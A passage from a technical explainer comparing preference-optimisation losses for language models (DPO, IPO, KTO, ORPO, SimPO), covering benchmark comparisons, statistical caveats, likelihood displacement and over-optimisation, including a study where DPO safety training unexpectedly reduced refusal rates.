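One-stage ORPO did much better than SFT alone, though, with 14.8% against 6.7%. For someone who has preference pairs, an untuned model and time for a single run, the merged loss is a sensible choice. It may also suit cases where the SFT stage has to be short. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in code, starting both ORPO and DPO from the same SFT models. After one pass of SFT, ORPO did better. After five passes, DPO had overtaken it, having gained 35% relative to its first score while ORPO gained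 14.5%. ORPO depends less on good preparation, but it also benefits less from it. (Both methods had some SFT beforehand, so this was not a test of a true one-stage run.)

Whether an SFT stage before full ORPO helps may depend on the data. Meng and colleagues got better results starting ORPO from an SFT model than from a base model, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues got slightly worse ones. Meng and colleagues trained their base models on a separate set of conversations during SFT, while Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the chosen responses from the preference pairs, so their SFT stage added no new examples.

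The merged loss also suits distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, because the student has to imitate good answers and avoid bad ones at the same time. *ORPO-Distill* (2025) uses the loss to steer the student away from incorrect reasoning. It sets λ to 1 for strong adaptation, even though the larger λ in the original ORPO paper's small MT-Bench comparison had weakened mathematics and reasoning.

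### SimPO: no reference, but still two stages

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, is the other main reference-free loss. It has no SFT term and normally follows a separate SFT stage:

loss = −log σ( β · [ average log π(chosen) − average log π(rejected) ] − γ )

The averages are per token, as in ORPO. γ (gamma) is a fixed margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues found that β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the example pair has a scaled gap of 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, which is 0.8 short of the margin. The loss is about 1.17 and the gradient weight is 0.69, compared with one half for an untrained pair, so SimPO gives this pair more weight than DPO or ORPO would.

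Moving γ inside the brackets makes the formula easier to compare with DPO's. DPO subtracts a reference margin that differs from pair to pair, while SimPO subtracts the same amount, γ/β (here 0.5 per token), from every pair. Zhao and colleagues accordingly interpret γ as a stand-in for a reference policy, an imaginary one that favours every chosen response by the same amount. SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond γ, though more slowly, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at its target.

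Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because it is close to what a model maximises when it generates text. DPO's implicit reward can rank responses differently. Of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response.

Averaging log-probabilities over length was essential. On Mistral-7B, SimPO scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, but only 11.9% when the loss used total log-probabilities, and the model then produced long, repetitive text. A longer response has a lower total, so when the chosen response is the longer one, training has to inflate its probability to put it ahead. Setting the margin γ to zero was less damaging and gave 16.8%. When the margin was too large, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly but its answers got worse.

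## Does any variant consistently beat the others?

The papers that introduced IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO each reported some advantage over DPO, but studies that compare several of these methods on the same model and data have found no consistent winner. The ranking changes with the model, the test and the settings, and many of the gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. There is fair evidence that, on paired data, losses that compare the two responses tend to do at least as well as losses that score each response separately.

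### Eight losses on a common grid

The most careful comparison comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also ran the tests of one-stage and two-stage ORPO. For each model and task, they started every method from the same SFT model and tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates. The project took 651 GPU-days.

Four of their eight losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term without its SFT term. The other four are pointwise and score each response by itself: ASFT, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and APO-Zero, a version of anchored preference optimisation. (Cal-DPO is really a hybrid, because it adds two pointwise targets to a pairwise term.)

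The choice of loss function hardly mattered on an easy task. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged 500 of its summaries. SFT alone won 36% of the comparisons. Training with seven of the eight loss functions gave win rates between 90% and 93%, with APO-Zero nominally first, and ASFT gave 87%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the top seven are practically tied. Scores were also close when the same model was trained on UltraFeedback, ranging from 10.3% to 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2 across all the loss functions.

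Larger gaps appeared with Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval scores below include the correction for length, and Kimi K2.5, another language model, graded MT-Bench out of 10:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best run | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 5.22 |
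| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% | 5.31 |
| ORPO (preference term) | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% | 4.96 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all these measures, but the ranking within the pairwise group depends on the measure. ORPO had the best single run on AlpacaEval but the lowest average over its best three settings, and SimPO led on Arena-Hard.

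Pairwise methods also scored higher than pointwise ones on Mistral 7B, though on AlpacaEval the lowest published pairwise score (SimPO, 23.1%) was only slightly above the highest pointwise score (Cal-DPO, 22.5%). IPO had the highest AlpacaEval score, 24.5%, but scored only 15.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.3% for SimPO.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the split could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to assign eight methods to two groups, pairwise and pointwise, with four in each. At 8 billion parameters, the actual division produced the largest gap of all 70 on each measure, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value this test can give. At 3 billion parameters, the division was significant on Arena-Hard, where the groups differed by 1.4 points on average, but there was practically no gap on MT-Bench.

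Despite the "common grid", the methods did not all get the same number of search runs. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO had 7 runs, DPO and IPO had 18 each, and the pointwise losses had between 24 and 36. The pointwise losses still came last, even though their extra runs gave them more chances of a lucky high score.

The researchers also compared the losses on mathematics, without a language model as judge. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and averaged the results of six benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the pairwise losses scored between 28.9% and 30.2% and the pointwise ones between 28.4% and 29.4%, compared with 22.2% for SFT alone. At 14 billion, the ranges no longer overlapped, with pairwise losses scoring 31.5% to 32.8% and pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. At that size, however, the pointwise Cal-DPO scored highest on GSM8K, with 87.6% compared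 with 87.3% for DPO.

### Why comparing the two responses might help

A pairwise loss ignores any change that affects both scores equally, just as Z(x) cancels in DPO. Adding 10 to both log-ratios of the example pair (+1 and −3) leaves the DPO loss, with β = 0.1, at 0.51. A plain classification loss like BCO's is pointwise and behaves differently:

loss = −log σ( β × chosen log-ratio ) − log σ( −β × rejected log-ratio )

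This loss rises from 1.20 to 1.39 after the same shift. For a gap of 4, it is lowest when the two log-ratios are +2 and −2. Training must therefore both widen the gap and centre each pair's log-ratios on zero.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think the second job explains the difference in quality. Datasets contain what they call prompt-specific bias, meaning that all the responses to some prompts tend to score higher than those to others. Pointwise losses use part of the network's capacity to remove this bias, although removing it doesn't improve the ranking of responses. The gap should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty, since the network has spare capacity on an easy task and performs poorly with either kind of loss on a very hard one.

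In a test of this theory, tiny networks with one to eight hidden units learned to rank pairs of numbers. When all prompts had the same average score, pairwise and pointwise losses gave identical accuracy. When both responses on half of the prompts received the same bonus, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but there was little difference with one unit and none with more than four. Measurements on the 8-billion-parameter models also fitted the theory, since the pointwise models retained less prompt-specific bias.

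The explanation is plausible but hard to refute. It depends on chat training being very hard for the 3-billion-parameter model and of intermediate difficulty for the 8-billion-parameter one, but no measurement independent of the results establishes this.

The evidence that the pairwise form itself matters is stronger. In most of the comparisons, the losses differ in several ways at once, but for two further scoring formulas the researchers changed only whether the loss used the gap between scores or the separate scores. With the formula from AlphaPO, a relative of SimPO, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on the mathematics tests at 14 billion parameters and the pointwise version 29.2%. With the other formula, a variant of DPO's log-ratio, they averaged 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7 billion parameters, both differences were only about 0.3 points.

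KTO is not among the eight losses, but APO-Zero is very closely related to it. With KTO's baseline fixed at 0 and both class weights set to 1, its total loss on the two halves of a pair is APO-Zero's loss plus 1, so the gradients are the same. APO-Zero's results therefore give some reason to expect KTO to trail on paired chat data. This evidence is inconclusive because Ethayarajh and colleagues found that fixing the baseline at zero made KTO worse. The comparison also doesn't cover unpaired data, which none of the pairwise losses can use.

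### Twenty losses on school mathematics

The broadest sweep of loss functions is by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, who wrote a training framework in which only the loss changes from one method to the next. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 20 losses, five times each. The model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems supplied the preference pairs, and the 1,319 GSM8K test problems supplied the score. Some of the results were:

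| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Li compared 19 losses with DPO. If all 19 were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. None of the losses that scored above DPO, including ORPO, has a p-value below this corrected threshold. SimPO does, but it scored below DPO.

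ORPO may have ranked first because of its SFT term. In a later rerun with three seeds, plain SFT on the dataset's own solutions scored 54.4%, higher than any of the preference losses. The sweep therefore tested preference training on a task where imitation works particularly well.

SimPO's poor result is probably due more to its settings than to the method. Li says that each loss ran with its published defaults, but the configuration lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. On Qwen mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results with β = 20, the largest value they tried. Li's settings also put the target margin per token, γ/β, at 5, compared with less than 1 under Meng and colleagues' settings. A margin of 5 means that the average token of the chosen response should be about 150 times as probable as that of the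 rejected one.

The five repetitions are also less informative than they look, because a software error gave every run the same data order. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. The accuracies of those runs still varied, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure. Li found the error and repeated the training for five methods with three different seeds. SFT again came first and SimPO last. All three IPO runs (52.0% to 52.5%) scored above all three DPO runs (48.2% to 49.6%), which hints at a real advantage for IPO at these settings.

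In the rerun, SFT led SimPO by 15.7 points on GSM8K, but that gap didn't carry over to other tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SFT led by 0.3 points, and averages over three tests of general reasoning were also nearly equal.

### A reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li also trained several methods on larger Qwen models, and at 7 billion parameters SimPO moved from last place to first. GSM8K scores depend on how strictly the test software reads an answer, however. The strict rule accepts only the required format, while the flexible one looks for a number in the text:

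| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first at 7 billion parameters and SimPO fourth. Li therefore attributes much of the reversal to formatting, and suggests that models trained without a reference learn the required format more easily. Even under the strict rule, SimPO led DPO by only two points, and each score has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone. Repeating the 7-billion-parameter runs added no information, because the data-order error made them identical.

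Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. To see whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3 billion parameters and found gaps of at most 1.6 points. This is limited evidence against LoRA as the cause, because the 3-billion base model scored 63% under the flexible rule but 11% under the strict one, so the check compared how well models followed a format that they mostly failed to follow. Li also lacked the hardware to train all the weights of a 7-billion model, so the check couldn't show how LoRA affects models of that size.

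The reversal still matters in practice, because a developer who used tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose a method for the 7-billion one would have picked SFT, which came last at the larger size under both rules.

### Other studies, other winners

In 2024, KTO looked like the variant most likely to be best overall. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which adds an SFT term to a DPO-like loss that needs no reference model. They tested Mistral-7B models at three stages of preparation on 13 benchmarks and concluded that KTO consistently did best.

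Their own tables are less clear. Among models that started from Mistral's instruction-tuned version, KTO had the highest average on seven reasoning tests, but only by 70.6% to DPO's 70.3%. IPO led on MT-Bench with 7.60, against 7.51 for both KTO and DPO. DPO led on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and CPO was slightly ahead of KTO on GSM8K. The clearest difference was DPO's low score on GSM8K, 33.6%, which was about four points below SFT and nearly five below KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues had also found KTO well ahead on this test, so KTO may do less damage to mathematical skill when the training data are general chat. But with one model family and a fixed β, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of its settings.

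The starting model also mattered in this study. When the researchers skipped SFT and trained the base model directly, DPO and IPO scored below an SFT model on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO came close to it. The amount of SFT also affected the ranking in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. When SFT used only 1% to 5% of the available conversations, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% the usually weak ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO.

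*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms on summarisation and dialogue, using more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. IPO and DPO finished in the leading group alongside several methods that use a reward model, but KTO did not. The DPO tested here collected new preferences during training, so the result may not apply to the ordinary offline version.

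That study also used a weak judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that agreed with the correct label about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the study could easily have missed such an advantage.

The model family can change the order too. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied LoRA training with UltraFeedback to three small instruction-tuned models. GPT-5.4 mini graded their answers on MT-Bench:

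| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 | 2.12 | 6.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 | 5.41 | 7.33 |

SimPO was the best of the four on Llama and the worst on SmolLM3. Apart from ORPO's scores, no result differed from the starting model's by more than 0.3 points, and such differences mean little on a test of this size. ORPO's collapse on Llama is too large to dismiss in the same way, but ORPO did well on larger Llama and Mistral models elsewhere, so unsuitable settings are a likelier cause than a general defect in the method.

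### Why papers still report wins

The baseline is often the problem. Hong and colleagues' ORPO model beat Zephyr, whose DPO training used β = 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the DPO training from Zephyr's SFT model with other values:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO with β = 0.1 | 13.4% |
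| ORPO | 14.7% |
| New DPO run, β = 0.1 | 14.0% |
| New DPO run, β = 0.02 | 16.1% |
| New DPO run, β = 0.01 | 16.3% |
| New DPO run, β = 0.005 | 12.4% |

Reducing β tenfold put DPO ahead of ORPO, which shows that tuning β could change DPO's score by more than the original gap between the two methods. The result is not evidence that DPO is the better method, because only DPO had been through a search. The ORPO score came from the public leaderboard.

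Giving every method the same β doesn't make a comparison fair either, because the best value differs between methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best results at 0.003 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1 for SimPO. A shared value of 0.1 would have been far too large for DPO and IPO and too small for SimPO. The best value for one method also varies between models. Liu and colleagues got their best DPO result on Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, at β = 0.02, and at 0.005 the model's output degenerated.

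Researchers who choose settings by their score on the final test tend to overestimate performance. Suppose 24 settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.8 points. The highest score would then exceed the true value by about 1.6 points on average, which is more than the gap between the best and worst scores of the four pairwise losses in the 8-billion-parameter comparison. The averages over the best three runs reduce this effect but don't remove it.

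Length is another source of misleading wins. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that a surprising share of RLHF's apparent gains came from longer responses. Direct methods can exploit the same preference for length. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the best DPO run produced answers about 75% longer than the SFT model's. On Mistral 7B, IPO led SimPO by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval with the length correction but trailed by 1.5 points without it, so a paper could report either as the winner.

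Language-model judges have other biases, including a preference for their own outputs. The usual combination of data and tests makes this worse, because GPT-4 models supplied both the UltraFeedback scores and the AlpacaEval 2 verdicts. A loss that trained models to match GPT-4's judgements especially closely, including its biases, would do well on AlpacaEval 2 even if people didn't prefer the answers.

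### Finding no difference is not the same as showing there is none

Li recommends plain DPO because none of the other losses significantly improved on it. DPO is a sensible default, but the data can't show that the losses are equivalent. KTO led DPO by 0.7 points in the sweep. If the reported spread is accurate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +3.9 points, so KTO could be noticeably worse or noticeably better than DPO.

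The Bonferroni correction makes real gains harder to detect. With five runs per method and a spread like DPO's, a loss would have to lead by about six points to pass the corrected threshold. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but the figures don't support this. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 40 runs of each method.

A claim of equivalence needs a different kind of test. Researchers would decide beforehand the largest gap they consider unimportant, say one point in either direction, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. None of these studies did so. The comparison at 8 billion parameters comes closest for the pairwise losses, whose best scores on AlpacaEval lie within 1.5 points of one another. Large differences are therefore unlikely at that size and on that data,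 but each score comes from a single training run.

Models with equal test scores can also have changed differently inside. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by the model's internal activations. The responses became easier to tell apart after KTO, but after DPO they became harder to tell apart in Llama and Qwen, even though both models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than before training. Nobody has shown what such changes mean for users, but they are a reason not to treat models as interchangeable just because their average scores match.

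### Differences that don't depend on a benchmark

The practical requirements of the methods differ more reliably than their scores. Labels are usually the deciding factor, since only KTO works without pairs.

Training time matters less. In Li's 7-billion-parameter runs, SimPO took about 330 minutes, IPO 335, DPO 360 and KTO 460. KTO's extra time is consistent with the additional forward pass for its baseline. The gap between IPO and DPO is probably incidental, because they need the same log-probabilities and IPO was slower at 1.5 billion parameters.

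| Method | Labels | Usual stages | Models in memory | Settings besides the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | SFT, then preference training | Policy and reference, or policy alone with stored reference margins | β |
| IPO | Preference pairs | SFT, then preference training | Same as DPO | β, whose scale depends on whether the code averages over tokens |
| KTO | Good or bad, on single responses | SFT, then preference training; larger models can sometimes skip SFT | Policy and reference | β and the weights for good and bad examples |
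| ORPO | Preference pairs | One combined stage | Policy | λ; also β if the preference term runs separately after SFT |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | SFT, then preference training | Policy | β and the margin γ |

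## Why can good responses become less likely while the loss improves?

DPO and IPO train on the gap between two log-ratios, so the loss can improve while both responses lose probability. Suppose training had taken the example pair here:

| | Under the reference | Under the policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −42 | −50 | −8 |
| Rejected response | −40 | −60 | −20 |

Suppose the log-ratio of the policy to the reference is −8 for the chosen response and −20 for the rejected one. The margin is −8 − (−20) = 12. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.26, although the chosen response is about 3,000 times less likely than at the start. Log-ratios of +6 and −6 would give the same loss.

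The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall while the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is a common finding, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if some fall, others must rise. The two example responses already had probabilities close to zero, so their fall freed very little, but an update that makes one response less likely usually does the same to many similar ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined steadily under DPO. The paper infers that similar responses also became less likely, and that responses unlike the training data became more likely.

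The loss is computed only from responses in the data, so it does not control which responses gain probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained a small network on a single preference between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The softmax function, which turns a model's scores for the next token into probabilities, helps to determine which tokens gain. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. The table shows an invented example with four possible tokens and one large step:

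| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Pushing down a likely token spreads probability among the others, but pushing down an unlikely one concentrates probability on the most likely token. Other tokens then lose probability even though they weren't the target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and notes that it intensifies late in DPO training, when the rejected responses are already improbable.

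Recent experiments fit this account. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), an image-captioning model often put more than 80% of its probability on a single token after DPO, compared with 50% to 60% after a variant that gives less weight to easy rejected responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogues. Probability gathered on outputs that were already likely, while the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely.

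### Why similar responses make it worse

Each DPO step raises one response and lowers another using the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the combined effect. With g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, one small step changes them by roughly

change in log π(chosen) = C · ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r )

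change in log π(rejected) = C · ( g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

C is a positive number that includes the learning rate, β and the gradient weight. The product g_c·g_r is large when the weight changes that raise one response would also raise the other. Some invented values, with C = 1, show what can happen:

| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c·g_r | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
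| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin widens in every row, but only the first shows the changes a trainer would expect. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, as in the second row, so both log-probabilities fell. The third row is a problem for safety training because the response the model should avoid becomes more likely.

Shared wording increases the overlap. Suppose two responses are identical except for one token in the middle. The chosen token gains probability, but the tokens after it appear in both responses, so the update raises their probability in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one. These two pushes need not cancel, because the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. If a shared token has a probability of 90% after the chosen token and 70% after the rejected one, the upward push is proportional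 to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

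Their proof that one-word answers are safe assumes that the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. Razin and colleagues analysed training in which it can change, and found displacement even with one prompt and one-token answers. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model describes each token by two numbers:

| Token | Negation | Brevity | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
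| No | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Never | 2.5 | −1 | −3.25 |
| Yes | −2 | 1 | +3 |

Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the prompt's representation along the difference between them, (−0.5, 2). Multiplying this difference by each token's numbers and adding the results gives the last column. "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so moving away from it also moves the representation away from negation, and "Yes" gains three times as much as "No". Once "Never" has become improbable, further steps shift probability from "No" to "Yes".

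Real models behaved similarly. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then used DPO on one prompt at a time. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" caused a larger fall in "Yes", from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

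For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal representations of the two responses. They trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, and with low-scoring pairs it rose. Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that similar wording would predict the fall, but edit distance, a measure of that similarity, did not. Shared words can explain the fall in pairs built from a template, but they predict it poorly in ordinary preference data.

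Interactions between pairs can add to the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step on a single pair worked as intended but also made responses similar to the chosen one more likely. The paper suggests that such side effects can make chosen responses less likely when a dataset contains many related responses.

### A model that learned to refuse less

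Razin and colleagues found a serious case when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals on more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose the preferred one in those cases.

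After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. This happened because lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result, since the training was meant to teach only refusal.

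Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the effect and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but their policies can still get worse as the loss improves. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

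As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates first rose and then fell. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and declined almost at once. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC, and showed little or none at the largest size.

A formula from earlier work on reward models describes the curve:

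win rate ≈ d · ( a − b · log d ), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the model and the method. The formula fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence for this exact formula is weak, though the evidence for a hump-shaped curve is clearer.

Ordinary training statistics did not show the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

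These experiments used fairly small models, but Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump at 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained Cohere's Command R models with DPO, IPO and a SLiC-like loss. Reward-model scores were highest when the chosen responses had a middling probability. Higher probabilities went with better factual recall, and lower ones with more varied text.

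### Longer responses

Responses also often grow longer during training. According to Rafailov and colleagues, Park and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO-trained models kept writing longer responses after their win rate stopped improving. Chosen responses are often longer than rejected ones, and length is an easy feature to learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of a model's own responses much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones.

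Park and colleagues proposed a correction that attributes part of each preference to length. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, quality still rose and then fell. The corrected model had higher length-adjusted win rates than the standard model, but it did worse close to the reference. Length is therefore only one of the features that training can exaggerate.

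It is also a separate problem from displacement. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the length of a model's responses and the probability it gave to the chosen responses.

### Which losses allow the fall, and what the remedies cost

The table applies several losses to the fall from −42 to −50 and from −40 to −60:

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
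| IPO, β = 0.04 (target 12.5) | 156 | 0.25 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.46 | 0.69 |
| KTO, both responses, β = 0.1, baseline 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 2.18 | 2.55 |
| DPO-Positive, β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.86 |

The DPO, IPO and SimPO losses can all improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Reddit summaries, all three methods lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses (averaged per token for IPO and SimPO).

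KTO reduces the problem. Its total loss still improves here, but the chosen response's half gets worse, from 0.50 to 0.69. At this point KTO pushes the chosen response up twice as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO's two pushes are always equal. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with short sequences and saw DPO and IPO shift probability outside the data. They found no sign of this with KTO, though this is weak evidence about large models. Yuan and colleagues conclude that KTO's behaviour depends on its class weights, so no general prediction is possible.

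ORPO's SFT term directly penalises a fall in the probability of good responses, but the fall can still happen. In the original ORPO experiments at λ = 1, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Other methods add a similar term to a DPO-like loss, and according to Shi and colleagues, so did the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron.

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), adds a penalty only when the chosen response drops below its reference probability. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

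loss = −log σ( β × relative margin − λ × shortfall )

The shortfall is log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen), or zero if that is negative. It is 8 in the table, which is why the loss rises sharply. If the chosen response is at or above its starting probability, the loss is the same as DPO's. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO-Positive and the methods with an SFT term made chosen summaries more likely.

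All such terms have drawbacks. According to Yuan and colleagues' equations, pushing the chosen response up more strongly makes it harder to lower a similar rejected one. The terms can also reduce quality. An added SFT term lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores in the tests of ORPO and length-normalised DPO. Liu and colleagues describe Cal-DPO's extra term as a way to keep chosen responses from becoming less likely, but Cal-DPO scored below plain DPO in the eight-loss comparison.

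A model can also get worse when the probability of the chosen responses stays stable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. The implicit reward stayed within 0.08 of zero for chosen responses and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

Filtering does not change the loss function, but in the refusal experiment it discarded at least 85% of the pairs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser to dampen the squeezing effect. Other methods update the reference model during training.

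### When a fall is harmless, and what to watch

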